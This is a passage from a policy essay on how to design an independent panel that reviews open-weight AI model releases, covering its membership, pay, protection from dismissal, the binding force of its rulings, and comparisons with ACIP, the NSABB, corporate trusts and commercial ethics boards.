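Schuett and colleagues suggest that the number of members should grow with the workload. The NeurIPS proposal, which has five to seven members, calculates capacity as the number of members multiplied by the hours each can give in a review cycle. Nine members working two days (16 hours) a week could give about 620 hours to a 30-day review, which is probably enough to question the developer, study the tests and write a ruling on one large model. If two developers submit in the same month, each model gets half as much attention. The busiest month therefore matters more than the yearly total, and the panel needs spare people it can call on. The EU keeps a reserve list of qualified candidates, though mainly to replace members who leave.

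Two days a week is too much to ask of volunteers. Axon paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or about $15,000 a year for the usual two meetings. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. The EU pays its panel members only for tasks officials request, not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, which gives them little reason to look for problems. A release panel should pay close to a proper part-time salary, because poorly paid members would have to find consulting work, and AI companies are the most likely clients.

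A release panel could keep three qualified people for each specialist seat and draw one at random when a developer submits a model. This would keep the random assignment that the Oversight Board uses while ensuring that every review includes the necessary specialists, such as a virologist. The EU's appointment of 60 experts suggests that enough qualified people exist. Different specialists might treat similar models differently, so the legal and lay members should stay the same from case to case.

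### A nine-seat panel

The panel below has nine seats. Three have fixed members, and the other six are specialist seats with three candidates each, which makes 21 people in all. Nine was also the median number of regular members at the FDA meetings of 2001 to 2004, which typically added four voting consultants.

| Seat | Reason for the seat | Tie to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluator | Judges whether the developer's tests were hard enough | Paid testing for developers |
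| Fine-tuning specialist | Works out what the model can do once someone removes its safeguards | Free computing or early access to models |
| Biologist with laboratory experience of pathogens | Judges whether the model's help would matter in practice | Work for biosecurity companies |
| Cyber security specialist | Compares the help to attackers with the help to defenders | Shares in security or AI companies |
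| Scientist who studies open models | Knows which research needs the new weights | Grants from developers |
| Engineer who runs open models for a hospital or small firm | Knows the practical uses and the available substitutes | An employer that sells model hosting |
| Lawyer, as chair | Holds the panel to its published standard and drafts the reasons | Clients in the AI industry |
| First lay member | Asks whether the public would accept the risk | Advocacy groups with industry funding |
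| Second lay member | Backs up or challenges the first, so that neither faces the experts alone | The same |

Two seats go to model evaluators, because the other members would find it hard to challenge a single one. A majority is five, so the four members who study dangers cannot refuse a release by themselves, and the two who work with open models cannot approve one by themselves. Each group has to persuade the lawyer or the lay members, which forces the specialists to explain themselves in plain language.

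The developer and the government liaison would give evidence and answer questions, then leave before the panel deliberates. If a specialist, such as the biologist, has to step aside because of a conflict of interest, the next person in that seat's pool would take over so that the panel keeps that expertise.

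## How can members be protected from being replaced or dismissed?

Even if the nine members are competent and free of conflicts when appointed, they could lose their seats after an unpopular ruling. Developers might want them replaced, and so might a government that wants its country's open models to spread or wants to keep a powerful model out of foreign hands. American officials replaced all of one scientific committee in 2025 and nearly half of another in 2014.

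### How long staggered terms hold out

Members with fixed terms know how long their seats last. If the terms end at different times, anyone who wants to replace a majority has to wait until enough seats fall vacant.

On a nine-member panel with six-year terms, three of which expire every two years, whoever controls appointments needs two rounds of vacancies to appoint a majority of five. This takes two years if they gain control just before a round, and four if they have just missed one.

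The same calculation works for other schedules. If *k* seats expire every *d* years, replacing five members takes *r* rounds, where *r* is 5/*k* rounded up. That takes between (*r* − 1)*d* and *rd* years.

| Length of term | Seats that expire | Time to replace five of nine members |
|---|---|---|
| One year | All nine every year | At most 1 year |
| Three years | Three every year | 1 to 2 years |
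| Six years | Three every two years | 2 to 4 years |
| Nine years | One every year | 4 to 5 years |

One-year terms, like those of Anthropic's trustees, protect members least, since a developer could delay releasing its model until the next renewal date. All the figures are for a panel where no sitting member already sides with the appointer. If two do, the appointer needs only three more and could get them in a single round of the six-year schedule.

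The pools of candidates for the specialist seats make the calculation more complicated but don't change the result much. Suppose the terms of one fixed member and one candidate from each pool expire in every round. The random draw would then give the appointer's people a majority in about 10% of cases after one round and about 90% after two.

A government with four years in office could appoint six of the nine members under the six-year schedule. With nine-year terms it could appoint only four, one short of a majority. But nine years is a long time in this field. A fine-tuning specialist who joined in December 2017, before GPT-2 existed, would only now be leaving. Six years seems a reasonable compromise as long as nobody can serve twice, because members who hope for a second term have a reason to please whoever grants it.

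### Seventeen dismissals in a day

Staggered terms don't protect members if someone can end them early. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and insurers have to cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge to patients. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members.

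HHS (2025) gave the timing of appointments as one reason for the dismissals. The Biden administration had appointed 13 of the 17 members in 2024, which HHS said would have kept the new administration from choosing a majority until 2028. The department also said that only a "clean sweep" would restore public trust, and accused the old committee of approving whatever industry wanted.

The complaint about 2024 has some merit. When most seats come up in one year, whoever is in office that year controls the committee for a long time. A release panel should spread its vacancies evenly, and anyone who fills a seat early should serve only the rest of that term. But even the committee's uneven staggering would have delayed a new majority for three years, and the dismissals removed that delay in a day.

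Kennedy announced the first new members two days later. Within three weeks, the new committee had voted to recommend flu vaccines without the preservative thimerosal. In September it voted to stop routinely recommending the COVID vaccine and leave the decision to each patient and doctor. In December it voted 8 to 3 to do much the same for hepatitis B vaccination, including the birth dose, for babies whose mothers test negative. The government adopted all three changes.

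The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts largely sided with them. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, applied a law requiring federal advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints and of the skills their work needs. He found that, even on a generous reading, only six of the 15 current members had any meaningful experience with vaccines. Choosing members had historically taken about two years, but this time it had taken less than four months.

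The judge suspended 13 appointments, the three votes, and a January 2026 memo that had cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee. The ruling is preliminary and did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. BioWorld's *Judge pauses Kennedy's changes to ACIP, vaccine schedules* quotes the judge as asking how a committee could meet "without nearly the entirety of its membership".

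The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, appeal judges questioned the block, and the chief judge said the order did not explain why the law allowed it, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). By then the committee had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings.

The dismissals took a day, but the legal remedy took nine months and left the country without a working committee. Health officials can restore a vaccine recommendation, but if a release panel's members were replaced and the new members approved a model in their first three weeks, a court ruling nine months later would come too late to recall the weights.

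Still, the judge could test the replacements against ACIP's charter, which lists the expertise its members need. A release panel's charter should list the expertise required for every seat and say who may go to court over a bad appointment. The medical groups could sue because ACIP's work directly affects theirs, but a private panel has no statute like the one behind ACIP and would have to write the right to sue into its founding contract.

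A charter also has to say what happens to releases when the panel has too few members to meet. As with a deadlocked vote, the outcome depends on the default rule. If developers may publish unless the panel objects, anyone who wants a model released has a reason to keep the panel short of members. Developers that sign up should therefore agree to publish no model above the panel's threshold until the panel can meet again.

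### Dismissal only for misconduct

The usual protection against a purge is to allow removal only for cause, a rule that shields members of Meta's Oversight Board from dismissal over their votes. A release panel's list of offences should be shorter and more specific than the Board's, with entries such as taking a developer's money or leaking confidential test results. An arbitrator chosen by neither the developer nor the appointer should decide whether the member committed the offence, and the member should keep the seat until that decision.

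Rebecca Slaughter's case shows why the waiting period matters. She sat on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and by law the President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed her and a colleague without alleging any of these, saying that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district court ordered her reinstated, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case. She was therefore out of office for 15 months before the final ruling, which went against her.

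In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the FTC's for-cause removal rule by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the officials who use it on his behalf must answer to him, and he must be free to dismiss them. The FTC uses that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them.

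If Congress created a release panel by statute and let it forbid companies to publish their models, the panel would very probably be using executive power, and the President could then dismiss its members for any reason or none. Members of a panel that only investigated and reported might be safer from dismissal. The Supreme Court mentioned investigating and informing as examples of powers that need not be executive, but it declined to say where the boundary lies. Congress may have to choose between giving a panel binding powers and protecting its members.

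The exceptions to the ruling would do little to protect panel members. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history, which a new panel would not have. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not settle the status of "inferior officers", who work under the supervision of an agency's leaders. Earlier decisions let Congress protect some of them. Panel members might qualify if a department head appointed them and could overrule them, but that power to overrule would make the panel less independent.

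The majority argued that if nobody can dismiss officials who use public power badly, voters do not know whom to blame. The three dissenters answered that the Constitution does not specifically address removing officials and that Congress had relied on independent agencies for more than a century. The accountability argument has some force for a release panel, since an overcautious panel could hold back useful models for years. But if a President dismissed the members to get one model published, voters could not hold the President accountable until the next election, when the weights would already be on thousands of computers. Fixed terms and published reasons correct a bad panel more slowly but with less risk.

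According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can also require the Senate to confirm members, set a minimum number who must be present, or require more than a bare majority for a decision. If a panel of nine needed six members present and seven votes to approve a release, a President who dismissed four members could not get an approval until the Senate confirmed replacements. That would protect against a hasty release, but not against a President who wanted to stop all releases, since dismissing four members would be enough to do that.

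A private panel avoids the constitutional problem because its members do not use the President's power. Contracts and trust deeds can protect them from removal without cause, as they do at the Oversight Board. Members would be safer from the government but more exposed to the developer that founded the panel.

### Letting a board lapse

An appointer can also weaken a panel without ending any member's term early. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on research that someone could misuse. In 2011 it made a decision similar to those a release panel would make, opposing publication of the full details of two studies in which scientists had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. NIH, which ran the board, had funded both studies. The board later reversed its advice.

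Reuters reported in August 2014 that NIH had since convened the board only once, in November 2012, although the charter required two meetings a year. NIH also scheduled three telephone calls on how to weigh the risks and benefits of making pathogens more contagious, but cancelled each at the last minute without giving a reason, according to Michael Osterholm, a former member. NIH said the board had not met because it had not been needed.

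On 13 July 2014, NIH e-mailed 11 of the NSABB's 23 voting members, the last of its original members, to say their service was ending. According to CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*, their four-year terms had run out long before, and NIH had extended them several times while it looked for replacements. NIH called the change routine rotation. NIH's *NSABB Meeting Minutes* (2014) show that the renewed board met on 22 October.

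There is little evidence that NIH was punishing the members. David Relman, one of the 11, had "some suspicion" that their positions had played a part but no objective evidence. Paul Keim, a former chair who also lost his seat, rejected the idea. Richard Ebright, a biologist outside the board, was certain that NIH wanted to end review of this kind of research, but Reuters printed no evidence from him.

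Whatever NIH intended, the arrangement was poor because for years members served with no fixed end date, and an agency that funded the research they reviewed could dismiss them by e-mail. A better rule would let members stay until their successors arrive and fully protect them from dismissal until then. If the appointer had not filled a seat within, say, 90 days, someone else would fill it.

The rule about two meetings a year failed because only NIH could call a meeting. Any three members of a release panel should be able to call one, and the developer should have to hand over its model for review even if no meeting is scheduled. Reuters also cites a former member who said NIH had narrowed the board's responsibilities, so changes to a release panel's responsibilities should need the members' consent.

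### Who fills the empty seats

Splitting the power to appoint members protects a panel better than consulting widely about candidates. For ACIP, officials normally e-mailed a call for candidates to 30 partner organisations, universities, professional bodies and past members, and a steering committee examined the applicants. But the health secretary made the appointments, so Kennedy could skip these steps.

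Three separate bodies could each appoint three of the panel's nine members. The bodies might be a national academy of sciences, an association of hospitals and universities that use open models, and a government regulator. The developer would appoint nobody. If the government filled its three seats with loyalists, it would still be two votes short of a majority. If one seat from each body came up every two years, the government would need four to six years to fill all three of its seats. The founders would need to check who funds the appointing bodies, because a developer that was a major donor to two of them could influence six seats.

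Under self-renewal, members elect their successors, so neither the developer nor the government can choose members once the panel exists. This suits private panels best. However, a panel of virologists who worry about open models may well elect others who share that worry. Self-renewal also fails if all the members are dismissed, because nobody is left to vote. A panel could get most of the benefit by nominating two candidates for each vacancy and letting an outside body choose between them. If the panel had no members left, the outside body would choose from a reserve list.

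### Pay, lawsuits and the next job

Members with secure seats can still worry about losing pay, so the panel's charter should fix their pay for the whole term and give anyone dismissed without good cause the remainder. For example, if five members earning $100,000 a year were dismissed one year into six-year terms, they would receive $2.5 million in total. That would reassure members who depend on the income but would not deter a company with a flagship launch at stake, so protected pay works only alongside a rule that keeps members in their seats.

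A developer might also sue members personally over a refusal that lost it business, or over something they wrote about its model. Governments can make legal threats as well. In August 2025, on the day the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, Kennedy warned in a post that recommendations departing from the CDC's list were "not shielded from liability" under the federal vaccine injury law. Defending against even a hopeless claim can take a great deal of a professor's money and time.

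Members need an indemnity, a promise that someone else will pay their legal costs and any damages if a developer sues them over a ruling. An insurer should back the promise, with premiums paid in advance, because a developer that promised to pay directly could dispute the bills while suing a member. Cover should continue after members leave, for rulings they made while serving. It should exclude bribery and deliberate leaks.

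The last pressure on members is the prospect of future jobs. With single six-year terms, every member will eventually need other work, and for an evaluator of 35 the best-paid offers will probably come from AI companies. Even without a promise from a developer, a member can see that a reputation for reasonableness could help them get hired. A ban on working for frontier developers for, say, two years after leaving would weaken that incentive. It should cover the same companies and the same kinds of ties as the conflict-of-interest rules for sitting members.

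Such a ban would put off some of the best candidates, particularly evaluators whose skills go stale quickly. Paying former members part of their salary during the ban would help, as would letting them work for universities, public institutes and companies that only use models. The developer should also agree not to hire panelists while the ban lasts. A former member who breaks the ban may risk only a modest penalty, which a new employer could easily cover, but a developer that hired one would be breaking its own agreement with the panel.

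## Should the panel's rulings bind the developer?

A developer that cannot dismiss the panel's members can still ignore their rulings, and if the rulings are only advisory, it breaks no promise by doing so. A binding ruling creates a legal duty, but the value of that duty depends on what a court would do about a breach, and how soon. A court that awards damages a year later cannot recall the weights, so the panel needs a right that a judge can enforce before publication.

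### Contracts, charters and special shares

A contract is the easiest way to create the duty. The developer promises the organisation that runs the panel not to publish any model the panel has refused, much as Meta promised to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on posts. But a court usually makes a party that breaks a contract pay for the loss it caused, and the organisation loses no money when a model comes out, so the developer might owe it almost nothing.

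A court can also order the developer to keep its promise. The panel would have a good case for such an order, because no payment can undo a release, but it would have to reach a judge before the upload. The contract should therefore require, say, 14 days' notice of any publication. It should also state that a breach would do irreparable harm, a clause that courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, usually respect. A fixed fine is less useful, since courts tend to reject sums meant as punishment and a rich company could pay the fine and release the model anyway.

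The developer could instead write the limit into its charter, the founding document it files with the state. Directors have no power to act against the charter, so a court can stop them. But someone has to sue, and it is mostly shareholders who can, and they may want the release. The directors and a majority of shareholders can also amend the charter.

A special class of shares deals with both problems. The charter would create a single share, held by the panel, with no claim on profits. The company could not publish the weights of any model above a set capability threshold without the panel's consent. The panel could sue as a shareholder, and under Delaware law it would have its own vote on any amendment that weakened the share's rights. As a precedent outside AI, the US government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel in 2025 that lets it veto certain plant closures. An AI developer should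 also need the panel's consent to hand a model above the threshold to a subsidiary or partner, because the developer's charter does not bind them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Since 2023, Anthropic has had a special class of stock, Class T, that does not directly control releases. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust uses this stock to elect most of the directors. The trust can also remove them, but it has no vote on other shareholder matters and no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing.

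If the trustees opposed a planned release, they could press the directors they had chosen to stop it, and replace any who refused, but they probably could not stop it themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. However, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the Trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed.

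*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the trustees have a right to advance notice of certain board actions. One of these actions is transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post by loops that describes the charter in force before Anthropic's listing. loops presumes that the notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors. Publishing weights might count as a transfer, but Anthropic has never published Claude's weights and so has not had to settle the question.

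Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who at the company would have the last word on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board.

Indirect control also depends on filling the seats. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, but in early October 2026 one of those four seats had been empty since May. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he would have decided the matter if the three remaining Trust directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it.

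Shareholders may also be able to terminate the Trust. In June, before the listing, Fortune (2026) described a legal paper that found a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could do so. loops found no such power in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Both groups work on the models whose release the Trust might oppose, though neither is an outside investor seeking quick profits.

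The trustees are distinguished generalists. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that in October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees would need someone else's judgement on a disputed virology test, and at present most of the people who could supply it work for Anthropic. A release panel could provide independent judgement, and the Trust's directors could give its ruling force.

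### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more direct power. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Such a corporation must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. California's and Delaware's attorneys general set conditions before they allowed the change. Under OpenAI's memorandum with California, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety measures, up to halting a release, even for a model that meets the company's own thresholds.

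As far as outsiders can tell, the committee does not have to approve every model before launch. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can step in after that decision, but if its members are busy or poorly informed, the release goes ahead.

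Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, told Fortune (2025) that the committee could request delays until the company had taken certain precautions, but declined to say whether it had done so. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had also held up other models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, he also said that the company had not pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence so far that an AI developer will accept a check of this kind. However, the public does not know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted, and a company can accept a short delay much more easily than a refusal.

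The committee's independence is weaker than its powers. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had its own staff. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year. OpenAI added a second such director in September 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

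OpenAI has also not published the contract terms that define a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders cannot tell how far the committee's authority reaches. The definition matters in cases like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before any release. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier failures of its test environments.

The arrangement has one advantage over a private contract, because the state attorneys general can act if OpenAI breaks its commitments. They have their own lawyers and no stake in a launch. But they got this leverage because a charity controlled the company and wanted to restructure, so they would have no similar leverage over Meta.

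Even clear legal powers can fail against a determined company. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, so the episode did not test what happens when a release is refused. Refusing one model would also affect employees much less than losing their chief executive. Still, a panel that refused a flagship model should expect the developer's staff to side with the company, because the value of their shares depends on the model.

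### A licence and the First Amendment

Congress or a state could require developers to get a licence before publishing powerful weights. This would cover developers that never agreed to a panel, and officials could seek fines and court orders against any that published without a licence. But licensing would have problems that a private agreement avoids. For example, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President could probably dismiss the people who granted the licences.

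California chose a milder law, SB 53, under which a large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework and the state can penalise it for breaking that framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law set a low floor, since a company could adopt any plan it liked and change it as needed, as long as it was honest about it.

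Three months later OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. Under the older framework OpenAI works with outside parties to evaluate models, while under the new one it "may solicit and obtain input". A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less, and a panel that enforced a developer's own framework would do the same.

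In June 2026 the federal government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after the company dismissed White House concerns that users could bypass the model's guardrails, Semafor reports. Fable 5 is a closed model, so the controls restricted sales. Forbidding a developer to publish model weights raises a different question, because the First Amendment protects publication.

American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", which means stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. An open-weight developer would argue that requiring a licence to publish weights is a form of prior restraint.

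The argument depends partly on whether weights are speech, and the nearest cases are about software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, needed a government licence to post his encryption program online. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no court checking them. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not a precedent. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did and not any message in it.

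Weights look more like the DVD program, because nobody reads 744 billion numbers the way programmers read source code to learn from it. But researchers do publish weights to share their results, and a court might think that a government choosing which models people may have is close to choosing what those models may say. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. The government's position would be strongest if it blocked only models with a specific dangerous ability, such as helping a novice grow a pandemic virus, and weakest if it required a licence for every large model.

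Judges sometimes allow restraints on publication when the danger is extreme. In 1979, a judge barred the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Refusing to license one developer's weights would likewise become pointless once a comparable model was available from abroad.

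If Congress wanted a licensing panel, the film censorship cases suggest how to build one. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed officials to review films before release only if they decided quickly, went to court themselves to block a film, and carried the burden of proof there. A panel reviewing model weights would need narrow written criteria, a fixed deadline and a fast hearing before a judge. A court would probably rule against a panel that could extend its reviews indefinitely.

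The First Amendment objection mostly doesn't apply to a private panel, because the amendment limits the government and a developer is free to promise not to publish something. The objection would apply if a law ordered developers to obey the panel, or if officials threatened developers who refused to join.

### How often advice prevails

Advice can have a lot of influence without being legally binding. The FDA does not have to follow its committees' votes on drugs and devices. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) looked at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 and found that the agency departed from its committees' advice in 22% of cases.

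That figure doesn't show that advisory rulings would be enough for a developer. The FDA was stricter than its committee in three-quarters of their disagreements, and more lenient in only about one in 18 of all cases. The FDA earns nothing from selling the drug, so it is free to be cautious, whereas a developer would mostly overrule its panel in order to publish.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises American nuclear regulators, shows how publication can strengthen advice. In 1956 a company wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The committee told the Atomic Energy Commission that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site. The Commission allowed construction anyway and tried to keep the committee's report private. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law, requiring it to review every application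 for a power reactor and making its reports public.

The regulator can still license a reactor against the committee's advice, but it can no longer do so secretly. (The Detroit reactor partly melted in 1966, without harming the public, but the cause was a loose piece of metal that blocked the coolant, so the accident doesn't show that the committee had been right.) Legal status also protected the committee in May 2025, when President Trump ordered its staff and functions reduced to the minimum the law required. An advisory panel that existed only by a company's choice would have had no such legal protection.

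No law or binding contract required Axon to follow its ethics board's advice. In 2019 the company took the board's advice not to put face recognition on police body cameras. In 2022 most of the board voted against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan for Taser drones in schools, which prompted nine of the board's 11 members to resign. Axon then paused the project.

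So the members got a result only because Axon had announced the drones before building them. A developer can announce a model and publish its weights on the same afternoon, so resignations could come too late to stop the release. The members could also resign only once, and by December 2025, long after the board had gone, police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

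### Between advice and a veto

One option between a recommendation and an absolute veto is "comply or explain", under which the developer must either follow the panel's ruling or explain publicly why it won't. This works for company boards because investors can read the explanation and sell their shares. For a model release, the developer has to publish the explanation before the weights, preferably a couple of weeks before, or nobody can act on it.

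A standstill gives others time to respond if it continues for a set period after an unfavourable ruling. The company still makes the final decision, but during the wait employees can object, journalists can ask questions, defenders can prepare, and the government can step in if it has the power. A developer that plans for the standstill would lose little time, since it could write documentation and arrange hosting while the panel works.

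The founders could also let the developer override a refusal, but only with a supermajority of its directors. On a seven-member board, an override might need five votes. If an independent trust had elected four of the seven, as at Anthropic, the other three directors would need votes from at least two of the trust's. The rule should count all seven seats, including empty ones, so that the company can't make an override easier by leaving seats vacant.

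The directors should vote by name and publish their reasons, because people hesitate to sign a document they may have to defend after an epidemic. An override also gives the developer some protection against a panel that refuses too many releases. But at most companies the same shareholders elect all the directors, which makes the board's vote a weaker check. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, requiring five of seven directors to agree would not be much of an obstacle.

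### When a standstill is worth its cost

Suppose the panel must review 20 models a year, each release waits 30 days, and society loses 5 units of value per wait through delayed research, products and so on. The total loss is 100 units a year. Suppose also that one of the 20 models would do serious harm, and that half the time the panel spots the danger during the wait and the developer does not publish. On average, the wait then prevents half of that harm, so the policy is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed 200 units.

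More generally, waiting is worthwhile when the harm from one harmful release exceeds *nc*/(*hq*), where *n* is the number of models that wait each year, *c* is the cost of each wait, *h* is the number of harmful releases a year without the wait, and *q* is the share of those that the wait prevents. The result changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly cost of waiting | Harmful releases stopped per year | Harm above which waiting pays |
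|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 0.5 | 200 |
| A harmful model comes along once in five years | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| The developer overrides a quarter of correct refusals | 100 | 0.375 | 267 |
| Only the four riskiest models wait, always including the harmful one | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Only four wait, and the harmful one is among them three times in four | 20 | 0.375 | 53 |
| The wait is twice as long and catches 60% | 200 | 0.6 | 333 |

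If a unit is worth $1 million, the break-even harm in the original example is $200 million. Waiting would pay for itself if a $1 billion harm, the House discussion draft's threshold for catastrophic property damage, occurred slightly more often than once every five years.

Screening helps more than anything else in the table. Making only the riskiest models wait cuts the break-even harm by about three-quarters, even if the screen misses one harmful model in four. Doubling the wait raises the break-even harm unless the extra month catches many more dangerous models. A panel should therefore focus on deciding early which models need review, and keep the review short. The catch rate is the least well-supported number, since nobody has measured how often 30 days of outside testing would find a danger the developer had missed.

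Letting the developer override refusals matters less in the table than one might expect, but only because the table assumes that the developer ignores correct refusals at random. In practice, it would be most tempted to override the refusals that hurt it most, which would tend to involve its most capable models. Refusals of those models should be binding, through a special share where possible. For less capable models, a standstill with a comply-or-explain rule is probably enough.

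An approval should never require the developer to publish. A binding refusal should lapse after about three months unless the panel renews it with new reasons. The evidence about marginal risk will have changed by then, and a panel that leans towards refusal should have to argue its case again.

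## What happens when the developer pays and picks the reviewer?

The more force a panel's rulings have, the more a developer gains by finding a reviewer who will approve. In two large industries, the company under review already chooses and pays the reviewer. Drug companies hire commercial ethics boards to approve experiments on people, and companies that borrow money hire credit rating agencies to judge how likely they are to repay. Both arrangements are decades old, and researchers know far more about the ratings than about the boards.

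### Ethics review for a fee

In 1974, Congress required ethics boards for federally funded medical research, two years after the press revealed that government doctors at Tuskegee had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for decades. A board reads the plan for a study and can approve it, demand changes or reject it. Most boards belong to the university or hospital doing the research. A commercial board's only tie to the institution or the sponsor is that it reviews the study for a fee.

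Commercial boards reviewed 25% of the experimental drug research in the FDA's data in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). They made up only about 2% of U.S. boards. FDA officials warned that the pandemic had disrupted university research in 2020 and 2021, which may have exaggerated the increase in those years.

In 2021, two companies, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to commercial boards, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in the data. Private equity investors built both companies by merging smaller boards. The mergers leave a sponsor with fewer boards to try, but a sponsor with many trials can still threaten to move them all to the other company.

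Sponsors turned to commercial boards largely for speed. In GAO's small sample, two commercial boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards inside research institutions took about 18. Commercial boards can pay their members and often meet every week, whereas university boards rely mostly on volunteers with other jobs. Both an 18-week review and the Oversight Board's six-month timetable would be too slow for a release panel. Since 2020, federal rules have also helped commercial boards by requiring most federally funded studies that run at several sites to use a single board, a role in which commercial boards have more experience.

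Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that review boards owned by private equity firms would be less attentive to the people in the studies. The companies have rules to prevent this, and some bar board members from owning shares and exclude sales staff from board meetings. These rules shield individual members from business pressure, but the company still risks losing customers when its board refuses to approve a study. Firms that sell biosafety review face the same risk.

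### The device that did not exist

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators tested the review system undercover. They invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They then sent a study plan to three commercial review boards, chosen partly because they required little paperwork.

One board approved the plan 7–0. The investigators had falsely told it that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The board could have disproved this with a quick search of the FDA's online database. The plan mentioned animal studies, but the board never asked to see them. Its minutes called the device "probably very safe", and the main change it wanted was a consent form that a fifth-grader could read.

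The other two boards raised so many questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one board later told them that the proposal was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

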